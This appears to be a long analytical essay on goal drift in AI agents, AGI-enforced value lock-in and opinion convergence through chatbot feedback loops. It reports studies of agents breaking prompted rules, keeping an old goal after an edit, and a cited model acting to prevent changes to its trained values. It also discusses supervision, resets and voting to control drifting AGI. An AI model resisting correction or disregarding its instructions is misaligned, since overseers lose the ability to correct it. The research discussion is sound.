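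This lopsided result is the best evidence in these experiments that an agent has a preference of its own, but it has other possible explanations. The agent may have been guessing what its users wanted. Some of the comments claimed to come from security reviewers or the legal department, and an employee who read that auditors had banned a practice might well stop, even if the written rules still required it, because the employer would probably want that. The comments favoring security may also have been more convincing than those favoring speed. Arike and colleagues raise a similar doubt about why their models drifted more from profit than from emissions.

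Models don't always drift towards the more humane option, either. Menon and colleagues had agents order the queue in a simulated emergency room and told them to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Critically ill patients could die while waiting, and hospital staff urged the agents to go by medical need. Most of the newer models still put the insured patients first. In this simulation, any preference they had for treating the sickest patients was too weak to overcome the instruction.

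In another of their tests, agents maximised profit for 15 quarters before the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried on maximising profit. The test can't show whether they were protecting their old goal, as the paperclip maker would, or had just missed the edit or continued the pattern in front of them.

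Researchers can identify forgetting fairly reliably by asking the agent to state the rule or by giving it the rule again. They can also show that pressure changes what an agent does, but they cannot yet say with much confidence whether the pressure created a new goal, appealed to one the agent already had, or led it to reinterpret its instructions.

### Prompted goals and trained values

All these experiments assign the goal in a prompt, whereas training instils values by adjusting the numbers inside the network. A prompted goal is a few sentences in a long text, and the rest of the text competes with it for influence over the model's response. Trained values affect how the model responds to all of the text. Talking to the model does not change those numbers, so each new conversation starts with the same trained values.

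Goal drift is therefore weak evidence that a model's trained values are unstable. If GPT-5 mini broke its rule because training had given it a preference for security, then a stable trained value caused the drift.

Keeping to a prompted goal is equally weak evidence that trained values will last. GPT-5.1 stuck to maximising profit under pressure, but it switched to minimising emissions as soon as Menon and colleagues rewrote the prompt. The model remained ready to follow its system prompt, and that readiness would serve whoever wrote the prompt. The main threat to trained values is further training, and none of these experiments involved retraining a model.

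Chen's small comparison of the two found that summarising the conversation raised violations of company policies by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's personal details, by only 6 points. We would expect this if the norms are in the network and the policies are only in the text. But the comparison used only nine tasks and didn't test whether either would survive years of updates.

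Trained behaviour can also shift within a conversation. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that models often lost their usual helpful-assistant manner during long programming sessions, though a single exchange could restore it. The benchmark measures how the models express themselves, so it does not show whether their values shifted too.

Arike and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only goals given in a prompt. They cite a December 2024 report by Greenblatt and others that a language model sometimes acted to prevent changes to its trained values.

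### Drift from what?

Researchers can measure drift only against a definite goal. In the trading experiment, the researchers wrote the goal themselves and sorted every stock by whether it fitted. They still had to decide what the goal meant, because an instruction to minimise emissions might apply only to new purchases, or it might require the fund to sell the oil shares it already owned. They added a sentence requiring the sale, which let them count unsold shares as drift.

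Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, after taking over from GPT-4o mini, returned consistently to its goal when the prompt stated explicitly that the budget included stocks the fund already held, but did not return fully when the prompt left this out. The incomplete return was probably due to uncertainty about what the goal required rather than a weaker hold on the goal.

In the game-building experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely towards the end of the largest builds, but nearly all of the unplanned work still served the game. Bai and colleagues could call this adaptation rather than drift because they had a written specification and a record of approved changes. In other settings, the two are harder to tell apart. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), there is no standard test for goal drift in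 general. A military system that changes its priorities may be responding properly to new intelligence, or it may have misread what its commander intended.

When an agent's values come from training, there may be no agreed statement of its goal to compare its behaviour against. Researchers could fit a utility function to a model's choices now and another a year later. If the two differed, they would have to work out whether the model's values had changed, it was playing a different role, or the first function had never described its values properly. Detecting drift over centuries would be harder, since people might also disagree about what the original values meant.

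## An institution run by AGI that is meant to keep its values for millions of years

An AI agent can lose track of a rule during one long programming session, so a single agent seems too unreliable to preserve an institution's values for a million years. But the institution can check its agents, restart them and outvote them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that these methods would probably be enough.

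### What AGI would make possible

"AGI and Lock-in" makes three claims about what would be possible if AGI existed. First, people could preserve a detailed description of a wide variety of values far into the future without losing any of it. Second, with enough investment, they could build an institution, run by AGI, that competently pursued those values until something outside stopped it or the values implied that it should stop. Third, if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the power to defend itself, it could continue for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

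The claims are mostly about what people could do, rather than what they will do. The AGI only has to be about as capable as a human, but it must be aligned with the institution's values, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that. Finnveden and colleagues think alignment would be easier for a dominant institution than it is for AI companies, because the institution could ban rival AI and so could use slow, expensive systems. The systems also need not share the founders' values exactly, since founders who would otherwise have to rely on generations of imperfect heirs might prefer a single imperfect handover to machines.

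Michael Plant, a reader, pointed out that this seems to conflict with warnings that alignment will fail. Finnveden replied that even pessimists tend to think alignment is possible with enough time, and only doubt that we will have it. If alignment fails, he and his colleagues expect misaligned AI to rule the world.

They think the arguments about storing information and resisting outside threats are solid. They are less sure that AGI systems would keep the same goals, because they can't rule out every possible source of drift, though they know of no credible objection to total stability. They are especially confident about millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation that stopped changing altogether could remain stable for that long. They also think a society could probably stay stable for a trillion years if it never met aliens.

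The historical record gives little reason to expect such an institution to last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years. But Finnveden and colleagues argue that past states fell for reasons that AGI could remove, such as invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technology and revolts. Removing only one of these might not help much. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged. Replacing soldiers, police and officials with AGI would be a bigger change, because coups usually need some of these people to join in or stand aside. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI than from people.

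### Storing values for a billion years

We still have the Bible, but we can't ask its writers what they would have thought of genetic engineering. AGI would let an institution store a whole mind and ask it new questions. The mind might be a software copy of a human brain, or an AGI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders.

In the online discussion of Forethought's paper, a reader named Trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to preserve a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) for a billion years with less than a 1% chance of error. Finnveden started from an error rate for ordinary computer memory, in which each bit has about a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping per day. At that rate, a bit has only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without flipping.

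Suppose the institution stores five copies of every bit and, once a day, resets all five to the majority value. It then loses the bit only if at least three copies flip on the same day. The probability of that is about

10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻³².

A billion years contain 3.65 × 10¹¹ days. Multiplying the three numbers gives an expected 0.0001 errors in the whole petabyte. With three copies of each bit instead of five, the expected number would be about two million.

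This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but an earthquake would destroy all five at once, so the institution could keep the data at five sites far apart. If each site had a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any day, and the institution always replaced lost data within a day, the chance that all five sites would lose their data on the same day at some point in a billion years would be about 0.04%.

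The institution would then need 25 petabytes of storage to protect one petabyte of data. Trammell wondered whether a civilisation that spent 24/25 of its storage on spare copies would fall behind less careful rivals. Finnveden thought it would need this much protection for only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers.

Error correction protects an AGI's memory from hardware errors. It would not stop the AGI from changing its mind about what matters after reading a persuasive book, because the hardware would have made no error. All 25 copies of its memory would record the new values.

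### What it means for the institution's AGI to have a goal

Finnveden and colleagues say that an AGI has a goal if it systematically picks actions that are good at achieving it, and they refer to Dennett's intentional stance. The AGI may make mistakes, but it must pursue the goal at least as well as an exceptionally competent, highly motivated human would. Its mistakes must also be accidental, so it must never deliberately undermine the institution. This second condition matters because accidents rarely damage every copy of something at once, whereas a saboteur would try to damage them all.

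By this definition, an AGI can have a goal without storing one anywhere. But the definition describes how the AGI behaves at a certain time, and an AGI that meets it today might stop meeting it after ten years of learning. To know whether it will, we need to know something about how the AGI works inside.

In reply to a reader, Finnveden said that if an AGI's values were stored in a separate file that learning never altered, the institution could preserve them just by storing that file with enough redundancy. Most of the paper's discussion of drift would then be unnecessary. He and his colleagues wrote it mainly with messier, more humanlike systems in mind, whose values might change as they learned. Their solution is for the institution to provide the stability that its members lack.

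### Resets, supervisors and votes

The simplest remedy is to restart each system often from a version the institution has thoroughly tested. An AGI that repairs power stations, for example, could start every morning from that version, so it would have at most a day to drift.

Some jobs, such as scientific research, require years of learning. For these, the institution could experiment to find the smallest change to a trusted system that would give it the necessary skill, and then test the changed system. Systems that had learned less would supervise those that had learned more. They might not understand all of a researcher's work, but they could stop it from doing anything catastrophic. The institution could also keep testing the researcher in simulated situations and might be able to inspect its thoughts directly.

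For the hardest decisions, the institution would consult a stored mind instead of a written goal. It would start a fresh copy, explain the case and ask for a verdict. The philosopher William MacAskill describes a version of this in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). An AGI would enforce a constitution, and people would store copies of the AGI in several places. They would periodically reload the original to check that its successors, which had kept learning, still had the same aim. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

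With a stored judge, other systems would not need to understand the institution's values fully. They would only need to aim to do what the judge would tell them, and they could ask it when unsure. They would also be easier to test, because the institution could compare their predictions of the judge's verdicts with the actual verdicts.

One judge might go wrong while learning about a case, so the institution could consult several copies and follow the majority. Suppose there are five copies, and each independently has a 1% chance of drifting to the wrong verdict. The chance that at least three go wrong is

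10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

or about once in 100,000 decisions. An institution that made 100 such decisions a year would still get about 1,000 of them wrong in a million years. With eleven copies, it would probably get none wrong.

But if one case in 1,000 involves an argument that misleads every copy, the majority will be wrong in at least one decision in 1,000, however many copies vote. Averaging had the same limitation in the "hot mess" experiments. Copies of one mind are especially likely to share mistakes, since they begin with the same knowledge and blind spots. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving each copy a different summary of the case, with the arguments in a different order, and letting the copies discuss it. This would expose errors that depend on how the case is presented, but not errors that every copy makes regardless of the presentation.

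Wei Dai, another reader, gave the example of a civilisation that has locked in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs discovers an apparently convincing argument that a new way of arranging matter would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument relies on a flaw in reasoning that all the civilisation's AIs share, and the new arrangement produces something other than pleasure. The AIs would vote to approve the new arrangement, and error correction would find nothing wrong.

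Finnveden broadly agreed. He thought that a truly open-minded civilisation that kept repeating its reasoning under different conditions would probably not stay wrong forever. He was more pessimistic about civilisations strongly attached to their current views, which is a serious concession because those civilisations may be the most eager to lock in their values.

### Telling drift from learning

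Suppose the founders of an institution insist that citizens make all major decisions by democratic vote. Centuries later, people can copy themselves as software, and a candidate makes a million copies of herself the week before an election. The stored judge, which has never considered this possibility, reads about copying, thinks it over and rules that the copies may not vote. It may have applied the founders' values correctly to a new fact, or its values may have drifted from theirs.

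Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs of drift:

- The new verdict contradicts something that the original judge stated so clearly that any sensible listener would notice.
- A less informed version of the judge hears a fair summary of the new reasoning and is confident that it breaks a rule the judge never wanted broken.
- The verdict depends on something that the judge itself considers irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

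An institution could look for all of these, but the test with a less informed judge is hard to use because good decisions can sound terrible to someone who lacks a crucial fact. A person who had never heard of surgery would be horrified to learn that a doctor had cut a patient open. The less informed judge should therefore object only when it is very sure, but then it will miss small changes.

The institution also has to decide which earlier version of the judge to consult. If last year's judge checks this year's, small changes may pass each year and add up to a large one. The institution can avoid this by always consulting the original. But after a million years, the original would have to learn an enormous amount before it could understand the question, and that learning might change its values too.

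The election case may show no sign of drift. The founders never discussed copies, the original judge might accept either ruling, and the order of the arguments might make no difference. The judge would then be filling a gap in the founders' values. Two institutions with the same founding values could fill such gaps differently and, after enough rulings, have little in common.

Some researchers would not want the judge to resist change so strongly. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled how a population's norms might develop when people use AI frequently. They warn that alignment methods that don't adapt to changing norms risk locking values in. The judge adapts very little by design, because it always starts from the same stored mind.

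### The corridor with an extra place

Old values are even harder to apply when the concepts in them turn out to be wrong. An AI's ontology is its model of what the world contains and how it works. If its goal refers to things in that model, and it then adopts a better model, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. For example, a machine that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal now requires.

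De Blanc studied a much simpler case. A machine believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc thinks the machine should most plausibly go to the new right end, though someone might argue for the fourth place.

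To settle such questions systematically, he looked for a translation between the two models. It gives the probability that each new place corresponds to each old place, and a second translation goes the other way. With a good pair of translations, either model can simulate the other. For example, one can translate a new place into the old model, use that model to predict what a step to the right will do, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as the new model gives. A computer searched for the pair that most accurately predicted both where a step would lead and what the machine would see.

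The machine can then value each new place s by

U_new(s) = Σ P(t | s) · U_old(t),

where the sum runs over the old places t, and P(t | s) is the probability that s corresponds to t. In the best of ten runs, the ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one, the second place matched the old second place, and the fourth matched the old third. The new middle place matched the old second place with a probability of 0.503 and the old third place with a probability of 0.496. The goal of standing at the right end therefore carried over perfectly. The new right end is worth 1 and every other place is worth 0.

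A different goal would not have carried over so well. Suppose the machine had wanted to stand second from the left. By the same formula, the new second place is worth 1 and the middle place is worth 0.503. The machine now considers the middle place about half as good as its goal, although under its old values no place was half as good as another. We can't use the old goal to check whether this is a mistake, because it did not cover a fifth place. The new preference comes from the translation method, and another method might have produced a different one.

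De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models of this kind, assumes that the machine's sensors and movements stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. The computer's search also reached different solutions depending on where it started. One alternative is to define the goal in terms of the machine's sensor readings, since new physics would not change those. But the machine might then tamper with its sensors instead of changing the world.

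If a stored judge learned that something it cared about was not what it had thought, it would have to translate its values to fit the new understanding without any method, as people do. Scientific progress would cause such crises repeatedly, and an institution meant to last millions of years might face many more of them than any human tradition has.

### Stopping inquiry

An institution that feared these questions could avoid them. If a subject regularly made its AGI systems disagree with one another or doubt the founding principles, the institution could keep them away from that subject and accept a safe but inferior answer. In the extreme, Finnveden and colleagues say, it could prevent all reasoning that might plausibly change its values, which would halt progress in philosophy. If necessary, it could halt technological progress too.

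An institution run by AGI could keep even incoherent values stable. Suppose the founders wanted all citizens to be equal and also wanted one family to rule for ever. An AGI judge could enforce both aims if it never considered whether they conflict, but if it thought about this for long enough, it might give up one of them.

Wei Dai asked how anyone could build a filter that reliably blocked bad reasoning when nobody knew where the flaw was. Finnveden answered that the institution could be "unreasonably conservative". Most AIs would do only their own narrow jobs, a few would work on engineering, and none would do anything that resembled ethics. He added that this seemed like a bad idea. Wei Dai also doubted that an institution could stop philosophy without stopping technology, since people often have to answer philosophical questions to use a new technology safely. For example, the invention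 of copying raises the question of who may vote.

A civilisation that stopped all progress could still last a long time. Ord estimates the risk that a natural disaster destroys humanity, or causes a collapse from which it never recovers, at about 1 in 10,000 this century. At that rate, the risk over a million years would be about 63%. Finnveden and colleagues think machines would be much safer. The worst eruptions and asteroid impacts threaten us mainly because dust in the air blocks sunlight and kills crops, and machines could run on nuclear power. But the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years, and will probably swallow the planet several billion years after that. An institution that stopped progress before it could travel to other stars would eventually be destroyed along with Earth.

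The institution would also sacrifice a lot of value while it lasted. Wei Dai argued that the size of this sacrifice matters more than whether lock-in is technically feasible. If the only workable method sacrificed 99% of the universe's potential value, perhaps few founders would want to use it.

If careful moral reflection leads almost everyone to the same conclusions, an institution that allowed such reflection would reach those conclusions whatever values it began with. Finnveden and colleagues accept that their claim about a wide variety of values would then be true only of institutions that refused to do some kinds of philosophy.

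### Taking power and keeping it

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson reviewed a book in which MacAskill argued that AGI could make values permanent because software can be copied and need never die. Hanson answered that immortal things need not have stable values. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change a great deal. Software can also last forever, but people keep changing it and it "rots" over time. Hanson also saw many good reasons to doubt that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module.

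These are good objections to the idea that immortality is enough to preserve values, but they are weaker against an institution designed to resist change. Firms change partly because new people join them, but an AGI institution could keep using the same minds. Software usually rots because the systems around it change while it stays the same. An institution that controlled all those systems could stop them from changing, but only by giving up much of its progress. Hanson's comparison therefore suggests that an institution would struggle to keep both its values and its ability to adapt.

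Hanson also doubted that any single power would take over the world, and he expected that even if one did, it would meet alien competitors in about a billion years. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, likewise regards competition between societies as the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. Better technology can end ageing and prevent famine, but two advanced governments can still attack each other. He suggests this competition might end anyway if the first country to develop advanced AI quickly gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology, if the major powers divided the galaxy by treaty, or if settlements in space turned out to be much easier to defend than to attack.

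If competition continued, the future might still be predictable. Karnofsky suggests that the most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive digital beings might come to fill most of the galaxy. Values would then converge through selection, even if no ruler had chosen them.

Finnveden and colleagues set aside the problem of rivals by assuming that the institution already dominates the world. It could then use its own AGI systems for every essential job and, if necessary, assign one to watch each human. They estimated in 2022 that hardware with about the processing power of a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour to rent, and they expected the price to fall. Watching other AIs would be harder, because a watcher might not understand what a more capable system was doing, so the institution might have to ban any AI more capable than its own.

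It would not need all of these abilities at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for only 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". At that rate, they would need 17 successful periods to pass a million years. If they had a 95% chance of surviving each period, their chance of surviving all 17 would be 42%, and it would fall with each further period. But if the risk began at 5% and halved each time, they would have about a 90% chance of lasting indefinitely. The leaders therefore have to keep reducing the risk per period even as the periods get longer.

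MacAskill thinks a dominant country or alliance is reasonably likely to emerge in the decades after AGI. He expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be, mostly through events other than human extinction or AI takeover. To prevent lock-in, his book proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, could spend centuries debating its values before doing anything irreversible. Hanson replied in his review that a central power strong enough to protect this debate might also be strong enough to lock in the world's values itself.

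### If no goal describes the AGI

Suppose Hanson is right about values in AGI, and that no statement of a goal predicts what such systems will do in unfamiliar situations. Lock-in might then be infeasible for any institution that kept learning. Its testers could confirm that a new system behaved like the original in every situation they had thought of. But they would have no description of its values from which to work out what it should do in other situations, and many of those would arise over a million years.

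The institution might instead fix a process of judgment by storing a judge. It could then run the judge to see what it decided, without having to describe the judge's values. If it had stored Fodor's frog, for example, it could show the frog a black dot and see whether it snapped, without knowing whether the frog wanted flies or black dots.

Keeping the judge unchanged would not always preserve the values that guide the world, though. If the judge's verdicts changed with the role it was playing, as current language models' answers can, whoever wrote the summaries of its cases might have more influence than the founders. The founders might also want to allow some change in values. Finnveden and colleagues say it could be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Values could then keep changing through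 a permanent procedure.

An institution could also achieve lock-in by stopping change in the world, even if its AGI systems had only habits. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees as long as the room, the boiler and the weather stay within their usual range. But the institution would have to deal with surprises, such as an approaching asteroid or a rebel with a new weapon. If its systems reliably responded by restoring things to how they were, they would be pursuing a goal as Finnveden and colleagues define it. "Keep everything as it is" is easier to state and test than most founders' values, though a judge would still have to decide which changes counted.

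## Chatbots and their users: how values might be fixed without any agent's goal

Values might also narrow through the way people and chatbots learn from each other, without the backups, supervisors and judges that an institution would need to preserve its values deliberately. Developers train language models on what people write, people pick up opinions from the models, and developers train the next models on what those people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) predicts that this loop will make a population's beliefs more and more alike, until people confidently hold a false belief and are hard to persuade otherwise.

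They use "lock-in" to mean that a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and persistent. This definition is easier to satisfy than Forethought's, because it doesn't require lock-in to last millions of years or to include every powerful actor.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose Anna guesses that a bridge is 40 metres long and says so to a chatbot. Its developers train it on her messages, and it later tells her the bridge is about 40 metres long. She takes this as independent confirmation, though the answer is based partly on her own guess. She then repeats the figure more firmly, and the chatbot learns from that too.

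In the formal model, one chatbot and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, everyone makes a new measurement with some random error. Each user combines their own measurements with the chatbot's belief, and the chatbot combines its measurements with the beliefs of all the users, who never talk to one another. More confident beliefs get more weight. The chatbot's trust in each user is λ₁, and each user's trust in the chatbot is λ₂. A trust of 1 means counting the other's confidence in full, and a trust of 0.1 means counting a tenth of it.

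One unit of the chatbot's confidence adds λ₂ units to each user's. The chatbot then takes back λ₁ times that amount from each of the N − 1 users. After a round trip, one unit has become (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units, so old confidence feeds on itself if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users and both kinds of trust at 0.11, the left side is 1.21. Old confidence then grows by 21% on every round trip, even if nobody learns anything, and new measurements soon have almost no influence. With both at 0.09, the left side is 0.81, so old confidence shrinks by 19% on every round trip and the group eventually finds the right number. Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold the group has no chance of settling on exactly the right number.

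The proof doesn't establish how wrong the group will be. Early measurements largely determine where the group settles. If 100 people's errors are independent, the average of their first measurements will typically be only about a tenth as far off as a single measurement. The result is more worrying if the users begin with a shared bias, or if the question is moral and nobody can measure the answer.

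Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, since trust of just over 0.1 is enough with 100 users. But they note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. If the chatbot averaged its users' beliefs, its trust in each would be 1/(N − 1), and the condition would become λ₂ > 1, meaning that users would have to trust the chatbot more than they trust themselves.

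According to Qiu and colleagues, giving everyone a personalised chatbot would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. That might still protect the variety of views in the population, even if each person became more set in their own. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a related model to work out when personalisation can preserve differences between writers.

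### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, using opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. One topic was whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", which was the same model with access to the group's opinions. They then stated their updated views, and GPT-4.1 placed each view on a scale from 0 to 1.

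On the Ginsburg topic, the group began in two camps, with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly everyone was close to 0.9. On all four topics, the group ended near 0.1 or 0.9.

The instructions probably encouraged this. They told the simulated people that the authority was an expert, that they must take an unambiguous stance, and that they must not call the issue complex. They also told the authority to choose one of the existing opinions, which ruled out a compromise.

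Copies of one model may also be poor stand-ins for people, because they share the same leanings before they interact. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) compared how much variety of opinion language-model agents lost in groups with how much the same agents lost alone. The groups lost more and ended up more extreme. In 53 runs, every agent that took a side took the same side. So interaction seems to make models converge, but people have different experiences to draw on and may be much more stubborn.

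### What people wrote to ChatGPT

For real-world evidence, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, and left out conversations that looked automated.

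To score the diversity of users' messages, they repeatedly picked two of the users' concepts at random and found the smallest branch that contained both. The score is

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T,

where T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and B is the number on that branch. If the tree had a million concepts and the shared branch always held 1,000, the score would be 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Completely unrelated concepts score 1 and identical ones score 0.

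Over the year, the diversity of these moral, political and religious concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Both trends were statistically significant.

A second test used the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences on what people write change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend suggests that the new version had an effect. On the main measure of diversity, the trend bent downwards at all three switches. Other measures showed broadly the same result for two of the switches but were mixed for the last GPT-3.5 update.

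The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users individually, allowing for the date, the user's language, the length of conversations and other differences. After updates, diversity fell on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The fall on the main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07).

Even if the new versions did change what people wrote, the loop may not have been the reason. A new version might have been better at certain jobs, so people brought it a narrower range of requests. We could attribute the change to the loop only if we knew that training on recent users' opinions caused it, and the researchers could not vary the training data. They say they are not yet certain why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary.

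I think the measure is a bigger problem. It tracks which subjects people mention, not what they think about them. A user who argues for abortion and one who argues against it mention the same concept, so they look alike. A population that agreed about everything could still score highly by discussing many subjects. The WildChat results are therefore only indirect evidence about values.

### Do people's opinions become more alike?

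Experiments with people can test one half of the loop, how models influence their users. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the person's own paragraph, their bullet points, or just a number showing how much they agreed with the proposal. Participants could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time.

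Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. On 22 of 29 attributes, such as how confident the writer seemed, the AI-assisted paragraphs were more alike than the ones people had written alone. They also made the writers' political opinions seem more extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. People on opposite sides might therefore come to sound more alike while appearing to disagree more. The experiment measured how readers saw the writers, so it doesn't show that the writers changed their minds.

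In a smaller experiment, AI pushed writers towards the middle instead. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Heavy users wrote neutral essays 68.9% more often than people without access. The 28 who used it lightly or not at all wrote essays much like those of the control group. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use it, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with. The models in the British experiment may have exaggerated writers' views because they always had some statement of those views to work from.

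Models can also change what people believe. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* found that people who wrote with a biased autocomplete tool moved towards its position in a survey afterwards. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found a similar influence on a simpler task, judging whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. When an AI disagreed with them, people changed their answer about a third of the time. We can't tell from either result whether opinions would keep converging through several generations of models.

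Whether a whole population becomes less varied depends on how many people use AI and what they use it for. For *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues collected stories and scientific hypotheses from people working alone, AI, and the two together. One task was to explain why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People suggested aliens draining the stars' energy, or an artist erasing an illusion. The AI suggested a sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of something like dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.

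The researchers measured diversity as the average difference between two randomly chosen answers. If a share x of the population uses AI, this is

D(x) = (1 − x)² · D(people) + x² · D(AI users) + 2x(1 − x) · D(between),

where the last term compares an AI user's answer with the answer of someone working alone. Suppose the three differences are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7. With no AI users, diversity is 0.6. If 20% of people use AI, it rises slightly to 0.62, because the AI users' answers are unlike everyone else's. If everyone does, it falls to 0.2.

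In the experiment, diversity fell most steeply when users copied the AI's answer. It fell much less when the AI only suggested ideas and people wrote the answers themselves. Using five different models with a range of personas also helped preserve diversity in most settings. The researchers simulated different levels of AI use by mixing answers from these groups, rather than observing a population take up AI over time.

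Some experiments have found that AI increases variety. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), stories became less diverse over time in AI-only networks but more diverse in networks that mixed people and AI, which ended with the most diverse stories of all. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) found that people who saw many AI-generated ideas produced a more varied collection of ideas than people who saw none. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI help usually narrows the range of ideas across a group, but that this isn't inevitable. Most of this research concerns creative work, and people may adopt a chatbot's plot ideas more readily than its view on a moral question such as abortion.

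### A result that nobody wants

It would be misleading to say that the system of chatbots and users has the goal of making everyone agree. A thermostat set to 20 degrees brings the room to 20 degrees whether it starts hot or cold, but the group in Qiu and colleagues' model would settle on a different number if its early measurements had been different. The thermostat also corrects for an open window, whereas nothing in the model would restore people's trust in the chatbot if they lost it. We can predict whether opinions will converge from the levels of trust, and we learn nothing more by adding a goal.

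The participants do have goals. A student wants a good essay, and a company wants customers. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, raters generally gave the AI's answers higher marks, and copying them took the least effort, so each user had a good reason to copy. No user had to care about the range of answers across the whole population.

A group that has passed the threshold can still look as though it is defending a goal, because it ignores new evidence much as the paperclip maker refuses a new goal. But the group does this only because its existing confidence outweighs the new evidence.

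### Would it be easier to undo?

Lock-in that nobody is defending should be easier to reverse than lock-in by an agent that resists change. A company could change how it trains its models, or people could stop using them, and no machine would try to prevent this. He, Qiu and colleagues (2025) also argue in *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* that early intervention may reverse the harm.

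The formal model supports this reply. Its definition of lock-in requires irreversibility, but in the model lock-in lasts only as long as the trust does. After 50 round trips, each multiplying old confidence by 1.21, that confidence has grown nearly 14,000-fold. If both kinds of trust then fell from 0.11 to 0.09, it would shrink by 19% on each round trip, and the growth would be gone after about 45 more. The users would still have their own measurements, so they would then move towards the right number.

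Real people may not recover so easily. If they relied on chatbots for long enough, they might stop forming their own opinions, leaving few people able to argue for alternatives. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) looked for a lasting effect in 61 students, about half of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks on five days. At the start, answers within each group were about equally similar. A month later, when everyone worked without ChatGPT, the average similarity was 0.39 among its former users and 0.33 among the others. The experiment was small and its final test was only thinking of uses for a sponge, so it is weak evidence about moral or political views.

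People may also not want to reverse the change. Röttger and colleagues warned some writers that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, which most writers said they would dislike. The warning had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't help either. Training a separate model to select less distorted paragraphs reduced the distortion, but writers liked the results less. A company that fixed this problem in its chatbot might therefore lose customers to competitors.

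An easily reversible narrowing of opinion could also become permanent if people founded an AGI-run institution while their opinions were unusually uniform. The institution might preserve those opinions long after the loop that produced them had stopped.

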